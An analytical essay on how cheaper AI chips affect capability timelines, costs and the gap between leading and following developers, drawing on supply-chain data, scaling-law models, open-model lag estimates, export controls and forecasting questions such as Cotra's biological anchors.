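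Some of the profit is now moving to memory makers. A Korean news report, 박's *엔비디아도 못 피한 메모리값 급등…삼성·하이닉스 협상력 강화* (2026), reports that Nvidia expects its margin to drop to 71 or 72 percent in the following quarter because memory has become more expensive. Nvidia cannot easily raise prices on orders it has already accepted, but it plans to charge more for new ones. Its commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, mainly because of multi-year memory contracts.

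Rental prices also reflect the shortage. A chip normally becomes cheaper to rent as better ones arrive, but CNAS cites data showing that the H100 cost more to rent in 2026 than several years earlier. Someone who rents compute may therefore see none of the gain in performance per dollar that specification sheets and list prices suggest.

### Which input is short

According to CNAS, the tightest limit on compute supply was packaging in 2023, most often electricity in 2024 and 2025, and chip production in 2026.

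Epoch AI studied the supply chain in 2025 by working backwards from chip sales to what those chips needed. The four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90 percent of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic dies. AI companies could still get more logic dies by outbidding phone makers, but they already had nearly all the packaging and memory, so getting more of those required new production capacity. The exact shares are uncertain because Epoch AI had to infer the number of chips from revenue, but even large errors would not close a gap this wide.

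Even so, logic dies became scarce within a year. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes about 90 percent of the most advanced chips, was using around 70 percent of its 3-nanometre capacity in early 2025. By the end of that year it was using all of it, and it delayed maintenance to produce more. The newest AI chips, including Nvidia's Vera Rubin, need this process, so the shortage was hard to predict from AI's small share of all advanced dies. TSMC also reserves capacity for long-standing customers such as Apple, even when AI companies would pay more.

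Packaging has become easier to get. TSMC's monthly packaging capacity grew roughly fivefold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. But memory is still in very short supply. High-bandwidth memory takes three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte as ordinary memory, and the prices of some ordinary memory chips rose more than 600 percent in 2025.

Chip manufacturers are slow to expand because demand may disappear before a new plant opens, and TSMC takes two to four years or more to build one. Repeated booms and busts have reduced the number of major memory makers from over 20 in the 1990s to three, and those three are cautious. They and TSMC invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, just as AI companies' demand began to rise sharply.

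TSMC's chief executive expects supply to catch up with demand in 2027, while the head of memory maker SK Hynix says the memory shortage could last until 2030. The example chip ships between those dates. If it launches during a glut, competition will pass most of the gain to buyers. If memory is still short, a forecaster needs to know how much compute the chip delivers per gigabyte of memory and whether its maker has already signed contracts for that memory.

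### When electricity is the limit

At a site with a fixed supply of power, operations per watt matter more than operations per dollar. Epoch AI assumes that servers, networking, cooling and other equipment raise a site's power use to 2.5 times that of the chips alone. The 100-megawatt site from the earlier example can therefore run only about 40,000 chips, which cost $1.2 billion at $30,000 each. Buying example chips that do the same work with the same power would cut the bill to $560 million, but the site would produce no more compute and capabilities would not arrive sooner there. If the cheaper chips used twice as much power for the same work, the site's compute would halve. The developer might pay extra for a chip with more operations per watt, since the alternative is to wait for a new power connection.

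Ordinary hardware progress doesn't remove the electricity limit. Operations per watt and operations per dollar have improved at about the same rate, so each dollar spent on AI chips still adds roughly the same power demand. If a cheaper chip leads companies to spend 25 percent more and uses a typical amount of power per dollar, their new chips will need 25 percent more electricity. Powering all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would take about 30 gigawatts.

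### How fast new capacity grows

Despite the shortages, production has grown quickly. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. It grew roughly sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after the success of ChatGPT. Growth may have slowed further more recently, but the evidence isn't statistically significant, and any slowdown could be a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

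Epoch AI estimates that the total stock of AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. It has grown faster than sales of new chips because it was small at first, so each year's chips added a great deal to it. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the stock will gradually slow to the same rate.

If the example chip took 5 percent of all spending on AI chips and delivered 2.15 times as much compute per dollar, it would raise the world's new capacity by about 6 percent. At 2.5-fold annual growth, the industry adds that much in about three weeks. A 5 percent share would mean about $12 billion of sales a year at late-2025 prices and volumes. The maker would need half of all spending to bring the whole industry the 1.57-fold gain, which would require a huge amount of manufacturing for a new product.

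### Demand for tokens

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) examines whether the supply of compute will keep up with demand from AI users. It estimates how many tokens the world's GB200 and GB300 chips could produce running Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters. These chips made up about 40 percent of global AI compute at the end of 2025. The researchers used 111 test runs on real hardware to adjust a theoretical estimate that was too high.

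| Tokens in each prompt | Output tokens per second, all chips together |
|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion |
| 128,000 | 500 million |

These chips could handle all the world's current AI traffic if prompts were short, but they would struggle with long ones. If every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as engineers at Meta or Apple, together they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. At the longest prompt length, the chips could supply only an eighth of the upper figure.

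Epoch AI expects this capacity to grow about 3.4-fold a year, while the number of tokens that Google and other providers process has been growing about tenfold a year. If supply and demand started out equal and prices stayed the same, demand would be 2.9 times supply after a year. Prices would have to rise until some users stopped using the models or switched to smaller ones. They would roughly double if the price elasticity of demand were 1.5, and rise almost ninefold if it were 0.5.

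The tenfold figure probably overstates the problem. Many providers cut their prices over the period, so part of the growth is a rebound that would stop if prices rose. Nobody outside the companies knows how many of the tokens came from small models, which need less compute per token. Capacity may also be growing faster than Epoch AI assumed in May, since its *AI chips* lists a later estimate of 4.6-fold growth in a year for agent work. But that is less than half of tenfold, and Anthropic has already tightened its usage limits at peak hours.

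In a shortage like this, a cheaper chip might not lower prices at all, but it could still let providers serve customers they would otherwise turn away and keep prices from rising as much.

### Cheaper models and more expensive leading models

AI prices seem to be rising in some ways and falling in others. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) calculated what it cost to run many models on three tests between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the lowest price per token that any provider charged. They then estimated how the cost of a given score changed over time, using models that offered the best value when they appeared.

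| Test | Yearly fall in the cost of a given score | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond, difficult science questions | 5.3× | 2.4–11.5× |
| Practice problems for AIME, a mathematics contest | 11.7× | 5.3–25.9× |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 4.7× | 0.7–32× |

The software result comes from only 13 price records and is consistent with no improvement. The other two results are clearer. On the mathematics test, a model that cost ten cents to run could match what a one-dollar model had achieved about three months earlier.

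Over the same period, the cost of running the best model available rose between 3- and 18-fold a year. Both trends can be true because the first tracks the price of a fixed score, while the second tracks the price of the best model, whose score keeps rising. For example, the best model might score 60 percent and cost $1 to run. A year later, a smaller model might score 60 percent for 20 cents, while the new best model scores 80 percent and costs $5.

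The cost of a run is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens. Leading models have become larger, which raises the price per token, and they reason at greater length before answering, which raises the number of tokens. If tokens become ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much computation, the new best score costs ten times as much as the old one. On the science questions, about half of the measured progress coincided with higher spending per run. The share was much smaller on the other two tests, possibly because those models improved more through reinforcement learning, which doesn't directly raise the cost of each answer.

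This pattern fits an elasticity above 1, since developers and customers bought much more computation as it became cheaper. But it does not measure elasticity, because the cost of one test run is not the same as a company's total spending. The trend for the best models also rests on only seven record-setting models for the science questions and five for each of the other tests.

The price of a given level of performance usually falls five- to tenfold a year. At that rate, if the example chip made running models 1.57 times cheaper and sellers passed on the whole saving, that level of performance would reach any particular price about two and a half to three and a half months sooner. For the best models, two to five months of rising costs would cancel the saving.

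## Who gains when compute gets cheaper

Cheaper compute can bring new AI capabilities sooner and also spread existing ones. Pilz and colleagues modeled how a single improvement does both. In the basic version of their model, developers differ only in their budgets. Real developers also differ in how fast their budgets grow, which chips they can buy and whose models they can copy, and who gains depends largely on these differences.

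### The access effect and the performance effect

The model has two steps:

$$b = f_h(i), \qquad p = f_a(b)$$

A developer invests *i* dollars in compute, which buys *b* operations, and the trained model reaches performance *p*. The function *f*<sub>h</sub> is hardware price-performance and *f*<sub>a</sub> is algorithmic efficiency. Together they give compute efficiency, *f*<sub>c</sub>:

$$p = f_a(f_h(i)) = f_c(i), \qquad f_c^{\,t+1}(i) > f_c^{\,t}(i)$$

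The inequality means that the same investment buys more performance next year than this year. On a graph of performance against investment, a better chip shifts the curve upward. This reduces the investment needed to reach a given level of performance (the access effect) and increases the performance that a given investment buys (the performance effect).

Pilz and colleagues distinguish three kinds of actor. Large compute investors spend heavily to advance the frontier. Secondary actors, such as companies that add AI to their products, invest a good deal without trying to lead. Compute-limited actors include academics, hobbyists and small collaborations. Suppose a capability requires more performance than any of them can reach. Large investors reach it after one improvement in compute efficiency, secondary actors after a second, and compute-limited actors after a third. By then, large investors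 have more advanced capabilities. Large investors therefore discover new capabilities first, and those capabilities later spread to the other actors.

Smaller companies can still find customers by specialising. In 2023 several of them sold models that were much weaker than GPT-4 overall but better at finance, coding or role-play. Once a capability reaches individuals, people may find many more uses for it, because hobbyists and academics have interests that companies don't.

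### A leader and a follower

Suppose a leader spends 100 times as much on compute as a follower, and neither changes its budget. If price-performance grows 1.49-fold a year and algorithms improve threefold, compute efficiency grows about 4.5-fold. The follower reaches any given capability later than the leader by

$$\text{lag} = \frac{\log R}{\log g} = \frac{\log 100}{\log 4.5} \approx 3.1 \text{ years}$$

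where *R* is the ratio of the leader's compute to the follower's and *g* is the yearly growth in compute efficiency.

The example chip then becomes available and cuts the cost of a whole training job by a factor of 2.15. For simplicity, we assume that anyone who can get the chip spends their entire budget on it.

| Who gets the chip | Leader's compute relative to follower's | Time until the follower reaches the leader's present level | Follower's lag on later capabilities |
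|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100× | 3.1 years | 3.1 years |
| Both | 100× | 2.6 years | 3.1 years |
| Only the leader | 215× | 3.1 years | 3.6 years |
| Only followers | 47× | 2.6 years | 2.6 years |

If the leader and the follower both get cheaper compute, the follower reaches the leader's present level half a year sooner, but the leader also reaches its next capability half a year sooner. The leader still has 100 times as much compute as the follower, and the follower is still 3.1 years behind.

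The same 2.15-fold gain was worth only 3.4 months in the earlier calculation, because that developer's training compute was already growing fivefold a year.

A lasting increase in the growth rate of price-performance would shorten the follower's lag. If the new technology made price-performance double every year instead of growing 1.49-fold, compute efficiency would grow sixfold a year. The leader would still have 100 times as much compute, but the follower's lag would drop from 3.1 years to 2.6 for every later capability. A one-time jump that both developers receive changes neither *R* nor *g*, so it cannot shorten the lag.

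### Growing budgets, ceilings and winner-takes-all markets

Leaders' budgets have grown. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost OpenAI up to $100 million in 2023, about 20 times as much as GPT-3 in 2020. If the leader in the example doubled its budget every year and the follower did not, the lag would grow by five and a half months each year. A chip that only followers could buy would cut the leader's advantage from 100-fold to 47-fold, but the leader's growing budget would restore it in about 13 months.

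Performance ceilings favour followers. A voice-controlled device that only has to recognise a fixed set of commands gains nothing from a model that also understands rare words. Once the leader's model is good enough for that device, a better chip adds little to what the leader can offer but still lowers the cost for everyone else. Pilz and colleagues call this limit a practical ceiling. A technical ceiling, where a model has learned everything it can from its data, may be much further away. Research they cite found one only in a toy experiment.

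Followers can match a leader's model without winning its customers. Google built its chatbot into its search engine and office software, which makes switching to an equally good rival inconvenient. The leader can also use its early profits to achieve economies of scale. In zero-sum competition, a tiny advantage can be worth a lot. A trading firm whose model reacts slightly faster can take profits its rivals would otherwise make, and one side may win a lawsuit because its legal model is slightly better. In such markets, cheaper compute can spread a capability widely while most of the income still goes to the leader.

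### The argument that cheap models will catch up

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that the leader's advantage in performance will eventually shrink even if its budget keeps growing exponentially. Their "meek" model is one that a developer trains on a small, fixed budget. They use a scaling law with a floor:

$$L(C) = 1070\,C^{-0.155} + 1.7$$

Both developers start with $1,000, which buys about 10²⁰ FLOP. Hardware improves 1.4-fold a year for both of them, and algorithms improve 2.8-fold. The leader also increases its spending 3.57-fold a year. After *t* years the difference in loss is

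$$\Delta L = A\left[(g_h g_a)^t C_0\right]^{-\alpha} - A\left[(g_h g_a g_i)^t C_0\right]^{-\alpha}$$

where *g*<sub>h</sub>, *g*<sub>a</sub> and *g*<sub>i</sub> are the yearly growth factors for hardware, algorithms and the leader's investment, *C*₀ is the initial compute, *A* is 1070 and *α* is 0.155. The floor of 1.7 cancels out. Putting in the numbers gives the following results.

| Years after the start | Leader's budget | Leader's loss | Loss on a fixed $1,000 | Gap |
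|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,570 | 2.26 | 2.39 | 0.12 |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 1.92 | 2.12 | 0.20 |
| 10 | $340 million | 1.71 | 1.80 | 0.09 |
| 15 | $200 billion | 1.70 | 1.74 | 0.03 |

At first the leader pulls away. Then it gets so close to the floor that more compute hardly helps, while the cheap model keeps improving. The gap is largest at

$$t^* = \frac{1}{\alpha \ln g_i}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{\ln(g_h g_a g_i)}{\ln(g_h g_a)}\right)$$

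which is 3.3 years here. With an exponent of 0.057, close to the one Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020, the peak would come after nine or ten years. The turning point is therefore much less certain than the eventual convergence.

The gap closes faster for people who only want to run a model. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the effective size of the model that a fixed budget per token can run grows ninefold each year. Developers who make a model ten times larger also train it on about ten times as much data, so someone who can run the larger model benefits from about 100 times as much training compute. This only works if someone else has trained the large model and made it available.

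The evidence is mixed. Models that cost between 50 cents and a dollar per million tokens had nearly caught up with the best ones on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. But in comparisons by model size, the gap seemed constant or growing. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's research brief *AI* (2026) calls the data suggestive but sparse.

The convergence argument also assumes that all developers train on the same fixed body of human text. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether the argument holds for reinforcement learning or for model-generated data. This is a serious limitation because developers now rely heavily on both.

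### The result depends on how one measures capability

A follow-up by the same group changes the conclusion considerably. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, call a measure of performance "meek" if the gap between a fast-growing and a slow-growing developer eventually disappears. For a measure *P*, this means

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\left[P(b^t C_0) - P(a^t C_0)\right] = 0$$

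for all growth factors *b* > *a* > 1. They call every other measure "mighty".

Any measure with an upper limit is meek, because both developers eventually approach the limit. A measure without one is meek only if it grows more slowly than log log *C*, which is itself extremely slow, provided its growth is reasonably regular. The gap between the two developers' log *C* keeps growing, and taking a second logarithm only reduces it to a constant.

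The same models can therefore converge on one measure and diverge on another. Suppose a task consists of many steps, and a model makes an error on each step with probability *ε*. If the errors are independent, the longest task it completes half the time has about

$$n = \frac{\log 0.5}{\log(1-\varepsilon)} \approx \frac{0.69}{\varepsilon}$$

steps. Assume also that the error rate falls in proportion to *C*<sup>−0.155</sup>. A leader with 100 times the follower's compute then makes 0.49 times as many errors.

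| Follower's errors per step | Leader's errors per step | Gap in accuracy | Follower's task length | Leader's task length | Gap in task length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.9% | 5.1 points | 7 steps | 14 steps | 7 steps |
| 1% | 0.49% | 0.51 points | 69 steps | 141 steps | 72 steps |
| 0.1% | 0.049% | 0.051 points | 693 steps | 1,414 steps | 721 steps |

At 4.5-fold growth in compute efficiency, each row comes about ten years after the one above it. The gap in accuracy almost disappears while the gap in task length grows a hundredfold.

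If both developers buy the example chip, the resulting 2.15-fold gain shrinks the gap in their error rates by 11 percent but widens the gap in task length by 13 percent.

Fogelson and colleagues compare two software engineers. One checks an AI agent's code every few hours and wants it to be correct. That engineer will care less and less which model wrote the code, because accuracy cannot exceed 100 percent. The other wants to hand over ever longer projects and will keep benefiting from the leader's extra compute. Chess shows both patterns. A cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion, so more compute no longer improves a program's results against humans, though it can still help one program beat another.

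Even on a measure where the gap eventually closes, the leader may pull further ahead for years first. A small lead is also enough to win a contract that goes only to the best model.

A forecaster should choose a performance measure that suits the use. For transcribing speech or sorting email, accuracy is a reasonable measure, and followers will catch up. Much of the recent growth in demand comes from coding and other agent work, where users benefit from models that can complete longer tasks and the leader's advantage is likely to last.

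### How far behind followers are

In practice, followers trail by much less than the 3.1 years in the two-actor example. Many of them release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed models from January to May 2026. The researchers measured the lag for each day by finding the most recent date when the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. When they instead required the open model's estimated score to be higher than the leading model's, the lag grew to six months.

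The average gap in scores was 8 points on Epoch AI's capability index. Since the best models have lately gained 14 points a year, 8 points is about seven months of progress. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example of how the two ways of measuring can differ. In June 2026 the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index from Artificial Analysis, a level a closed model had reached only 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model by then scored 60.

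Public tests probably overstate the abilities of open models, because developers may tune their models for those tests. *How far behind are open models* compares 17 tests and finds a lag of four to six months on public ones, but eight to ten months on those with private questions. Lags are also longer for specialised skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity as of October 2026 and about seven months in working out furniture assembly from photographs. According to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), a British government institute estimated four to seven months for cybersecurity. Leading companies also keep some of their best models private, so the true lags may be longer than any of these figures.

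Frontier performance reaches home computers within about a year. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a single gaming GPU, costing under $2,500, were between 6.3 months behind the best models, on an index of many tests, and 12.4 months behind, in a ranking based on which answers people preferred. The study assumed short conversations. With 20,000 tokens of text, the largest model that fits would shrink from about 40 billion parameters to about 25 billion, because intermediate results also take up memory.

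These lags also limit how long society has to prepare for dangerous capabilities. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leaders use their head start to build defences, for example by finding software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open model, had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per attack. If compute were the whole cost, a chip that made the model 2.15 times cheaper to run would cut this to about $470.

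### How much of the catching up is due to hardware

Better chips explain only a small part of these short lags. Epoch AI estimates that developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability. If the price-performance of chips also grows by 49 percent a year, hardware accounts for about 18 percent of the yearly fall in training cost, measured in logarithms. A slower estimate of algorithmic progress, threefold a year, raises hardware's share to 27 percent. Gundlach and colleagues measured a five- to tenfold yearly fall in the price of running models, which implies a similar hardware share of 17 to 25 percent.

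The same pattern appears in individual models. Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, appeared less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 on Epoch AI's index, close to GPT-5's 150. It took about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, while a speculative estimate for GPT-5 is 7 × 10²⁵. Cheaper chips cannot explain this elevenfold difference, because it is in the number of operations, not their price.

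On gaming GPUs, too, most of the improvement came from the models. Nvidia's RTX 5090 has room for about 40 billion parameters, compared with 28 billion on the older RTX 4090. But the older card has room for both a 27-billion-parameter model that scored 36 percent on a test of difficult science questions in June 2024 and a 7.8-billion-parameter model that scored 63 percent by March 2025.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether developers with a tenth of a leader's compute stay so close to it by inventing better algorithms, copying its methods or learning from its models. The first explanation seems unlikely because researchers at leading companies can run more experiments, and early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living.

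Copying methods helps followers. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. But leaders can copy followers too, especially when the followers publish their models. A follower also needs time for its own training run, and the leader keeps improving in the meantime.

Distillation is the most plausible explanation, since it helps the follower much more than the leader. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter model on outputs from its larger R1 model, and the smaller model scored 73 percent on a mathematics contest, compared with R1's 80 percent. A version with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 29 percent, so developers can shrink a model only so far. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can make up for a severalfold difference in compute, but probably not a tenfold one.

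The measured lags are roughly consistent with that guess. If a follower had a tenth of the leader's compute and both developers' effective compute grew 15-fold a year, the follower would be ten months behind. A lag of four to seven months would mean that distillation and other advantages multiplied the follower's effective compute by two to four. A lag of eight to ten months, as on the private tests, would mean that they added little.

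Released weights are an even larger shortcut, because the user pays nothing for training. A new chip helps such a user if it makes inference cheaper or has enough memory for a larger model, but it cannot give them a capability that no released model has.

### Who has the compute

The leading developers do not yet use most of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five of them used for research, training and inference at the end of 2025, measured in the equivalent number of H100 chips.

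| Developer | Central estimate | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

These add up to 6.1 million. Chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by then, but Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that only 12 to 16 million were in operation, depending on how long installation takes. The five developers used 38 to 51 percent of the compute in operation. The rest ran smaller developers' models, open models and other kinds of AI, such as the systems that choose posts and advertisements on social media.

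The leading AI companies' share of the world's computing power is probably growing. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2025, while the world's tripled. If OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20 percent of the total and their computing power kept growing a third faster than the world's, they would have about 80 percent within five years. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that, as of November 2026, Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

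This matters for the example chip because its first buyers may be the companies that can pay most. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent one entire data centre and part of another from xAI for up to $15 billion a year, more than it spent on all its compute in 2025. If leaders bought the chip's whole first year of production, their advantage in the two-actor example would rise to 215-fold. It would return to 100-fold once followers could buy the chip too, if nothing else changed.

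### Custom chips and export controls

Google and Amazon design some chips that never go on general sale, and Pilz and colleagues expect internal teams to pay less for them and get them earlier. At the end of 2025, Google got about 2.6 times as much peak performance per dollar from its TPU v6e as other companies got from Nvidia's GB300, partly because Google doesn't pay Nvidia's margin.

A company that designs its own chips may rent some of them to others. Google says that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as business users of its own Gemini models. Anthropic rents TPUs from Google and Trainium chips from Amazon. At the end of 2025, it was using Trainium chips equivalent to about 500,000 H100s at one Amazon site in Indiana. A custom chip can help a rival of its maker, though the maker decides who may rent it and at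 what price. If a leading developer bought the company behind the example chip and kept the chips to itself, followers would get none of the gain.

Export controls exclude buyers by country. The US restricts Chinese developers' access to advanced chips, and China's own AI chips are behind. Chinese companies can still smuggle chips or rent them through foreign cloud services. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed US ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. This lag does not measure the effect of the controls, because it also reflects differences in spending and research. Epoch AI expects that the gap in compute will not narrow much over the next two or three years, but is less sure about the longer term.

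The effect of a control depends on whether it blocks one improvement or a whole series. If the follower in the two-actor example cannot buy the example chip but gets every other improvement, its lag grows once, from 3.1 years to 3.6. If it gets no further hardware improvements and relies on threefold annual growth in algorithmic efficiency, it needs 4.2 years to reach the leader's present level. After that, its lag grows by more than four months each year.

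Fogelson and colleagues argue that even a lasting restriction only delays a country on a meek measure, as long as its hardware and algorithms keep improving somewhat. On a mighty measure, it can keep the country behind permanently. A restriction might therefore do little to stop a country from eventually automating phishing emails, which requires a fixed level of skill, but still keep it behind in contests where the stronger model wins.

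A new kind of chip could also weaken the controls. If a Chinese company could make the example chip entirely in domestic factories and US developers could not buy it, the "only followers" row of the table would apply. A 100-fold lead in compute would then shrink to 47-fold until the leader found a comparable chip or increased its budget.

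## Writing and judging forecasts about new hardware

The example chip is forecast to bring new AI capabilities forward by about two months. Nobody can check that forecast directly, because it compares the real world with one in which the chip never shipped. A forecaster can instead predict observable things, such as how many of the chips companies buy and when an AI model reaches a given benchmark score.

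The Brier score is a common measure of accuracy for forecasts on yes-or-no questions. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 13 percent scores 0.017 if the event doesn't happen and 0.757 if it does. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, because forecasters' records on these help to decide whose longer-range forecasts deserve weight. For the example chip, an early question might be whether its maker will publish an independently checked benchmark result within 18 months.

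### Questions that organisers could and couldn't settle

A good forecasting question includes a source of evidence and a fallback in case that source fails. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) is about whether anyone will train a model using at least 10²⁷ FLOP before June 2027. The organisers will rely first on developers' statements, then on Epoch AI's estimates, and will consult experts if neither exists. They will cancel the question if they learn that such a model already existed when the question opened.

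Questions about hardware prices have worked less well. On the forecasting website Metaculus, 47 people answered *What will be the lowest tabulated cost of a teraflop* (2018), but the organisers declared the result ambiguous. Another Metaculus question, *What will be the average top price performance*, used a graphics benchmark. The middle half of the forecast for one date ran from 61 to 75 points per dollar, but the result was below 40, the bottom of the scale. The result for another date in the same series was 80. A chip shortage can move retail prices this much even if the chips themselves haven't changed. Forecasters did better on Metaculus' *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training*, where the median forecast for one date was about 17,000 and the result was 13,500.

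### Will photonic chips be everywhere by 2030?

Photonic tensor cores are circuits that multiply matrices with light. In December 2024, forecasters on Matthew Barnett's Metaculus question *Will photonic tensor cores be ubiquitous in machine learning by 2030?* gave a 13 percent chance, with a range of 5 to 21 percent. A few months earlier, the median was also 13 percent but the mean was 16.6 percent, so a minority of forecasters were much more optimistic than the rest. By November 2025 the forecast had fallen to 7 percent, according to a link on the page for isinlor's *Quantum-enhanced machine learning by 2040?* (2022).

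The passage of time could explain part of that drop, even without bad news about photonics. If the chance were spread evenly over the years to 2030, it would fall from 13 percent to about 11 percent after 11 months. The number of forecasters rose only from 96 to 97, so the rest of the drop may come from a few people changing their minds.

"Ubiquitous" could mean that most AI companies own a photonic processor, or that such processors do most of the world's AI computing. The first could easily happen without the second, so a forecaster should look for the exact threshold before using the percentage. Even if the second happened, it would not show whether AI had advanced any sooner.

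Other draft questions use numbers but have similar problems. One is about the year in which 3,000 optical computers will first be sold. Someone would have to decide whether an electronic computer with optical links counts. Even 3,000 processors like Lightelligence's PACE would together perform only about as many operations per second as two Nvidia B300s.

Another draft question was about how many FLOP per second per dollar Nvidia's most advanced chip would offer in 2025. Under its definition, every operation counts as one FLOP, however few bits the numbers have. A forecaster could predict the B300 perfectly and still be wrong by a factor of three, depending on whether the organisers used the chip's 4-bit or 8-bit speed.

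### How Cotra's model used compute prices to date transformative AI

The best-known forecast built on falling compute prices is the "biological anchors" model, which Ajeya Cotra published in 2020 at the foundation Open Philanthropy. It estimates when developers could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy as profoundly as the industrial revolution did. They can afford it in the first year *y* when

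$$S(y) \times H(y) \times A(y) \ge R$$

where *S* is spending on the largest training run, *H* is the number of operations a dollar buys, *A* is the improvement in algorithms since 2020, and *R* is the compute that training would have needed with 2020 algorithms.

Nobody knows *R*, so Cotra estimated it from the computing power of the human brain, the computation in a human lifetime or in all of evolution, and the information in the genome. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* points out that these estimates span more than 20 orders of magnitude. The model works out a date for each possible *R* and weights each date by the probability of that *R*. With Cotra's best guesses, the chance that enough compute would be affordable was 46 percent by 2050 and 78 percent by 2100. Cotra's own median date for transformative AI was 2050, which she moved to 2040 in 2022.

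That year the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who had excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. Three of its questions resembled Cotra's inputs, and 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each. Hadshar (2023) compared their median answers with Cotra's in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. The last column of the table adds more recent figures.

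| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters | Since then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per dollar | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ in 2025 | 7 × 10¹⁷ in 2024 | About 3 × 10¹⁸ in late 2025 |
| Time for the price of compute to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | 1.7 years |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 | Up to $100 million in 2023 (GPT-4) |
| Time for that cost to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years | 7 months |
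| Time for algorithms to halve the compute needed | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years | 8 months |

The recent figure for operations per dollar is a rough calculation. Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar bought about 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second at the end of 2025. Dividing by 16 bits and assuming that a chip runs for three years at 40 percent of its peak gives 3.3 × 10¹⁸ operations per dollar, not counting the cost of servers and electricity. The doubling time for training costs comes from Epoch AI's estimate that they grow 3.5-fold a year.

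Cotra's hardware figure looks good partly because she corrected it in 2022, raising her starting point for operations per dollar nearly tenfold because newer chips were better, large companies got discounts and chips spent less time idle. The superforecasters were forecasting retail prices, which explains most of the gap between their figures and hers. Some also started from outdated figures and so predicted future prices higher than prices at the time.

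Prices have fallen faster than either forecast over the last three years, but that is too short a period to determine the average rate of decline through 2050 or 2100. Hadshar found that the long-run disagreement was mostly about whether new technologies such as optical computing would make compute much cheaper. Cotra considered her hardware forecasts the least robust in her report, especially those for the years after 2040.

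### Which inputs move the date

With the superforecasters' inputs, Cotra's model gives a 20 percent chance of enough compute by 2050 instead of 46 percent, and the median date for transformative AI moves from 2050 to about 2090. Growth in spending accounts for the largest share of the difference, followed by the price of compute. The median is about 2065 with the superforecasters' more optimistic inputs and after 2100 with their more pessimistic ones.

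A simplified version of the model shows why. Suppose a capability is 25 years away if spending doubles every 2.5 years, the price of compute halves every 2.5 years, and algorithmic progress halves the compute needed every three years. The rates add, so effective compute doubles 1/2.5 + 1/2.5 + 1/3, or about 1.13, times per year. In the table, one input changes at a time.

| Change | Wait |
|---|---|
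| None | 25 years |
| Price halves every 4.1 years, as superforecasters expected | 29 years |
| Price halves every 1.7 years, as it has recently | 21 years |
| Spending doubles every 8.4 years, as superforecasters expected | 33 years |
| Algorithms improve threefold a year, as they have recently | 12 years |

The real model limits how far spending and algorithms can grow, so these waits only indicate which inputs matter. If growth were that slow, the example chip's 1.57-fold gain would be worth about seven months instead of two.

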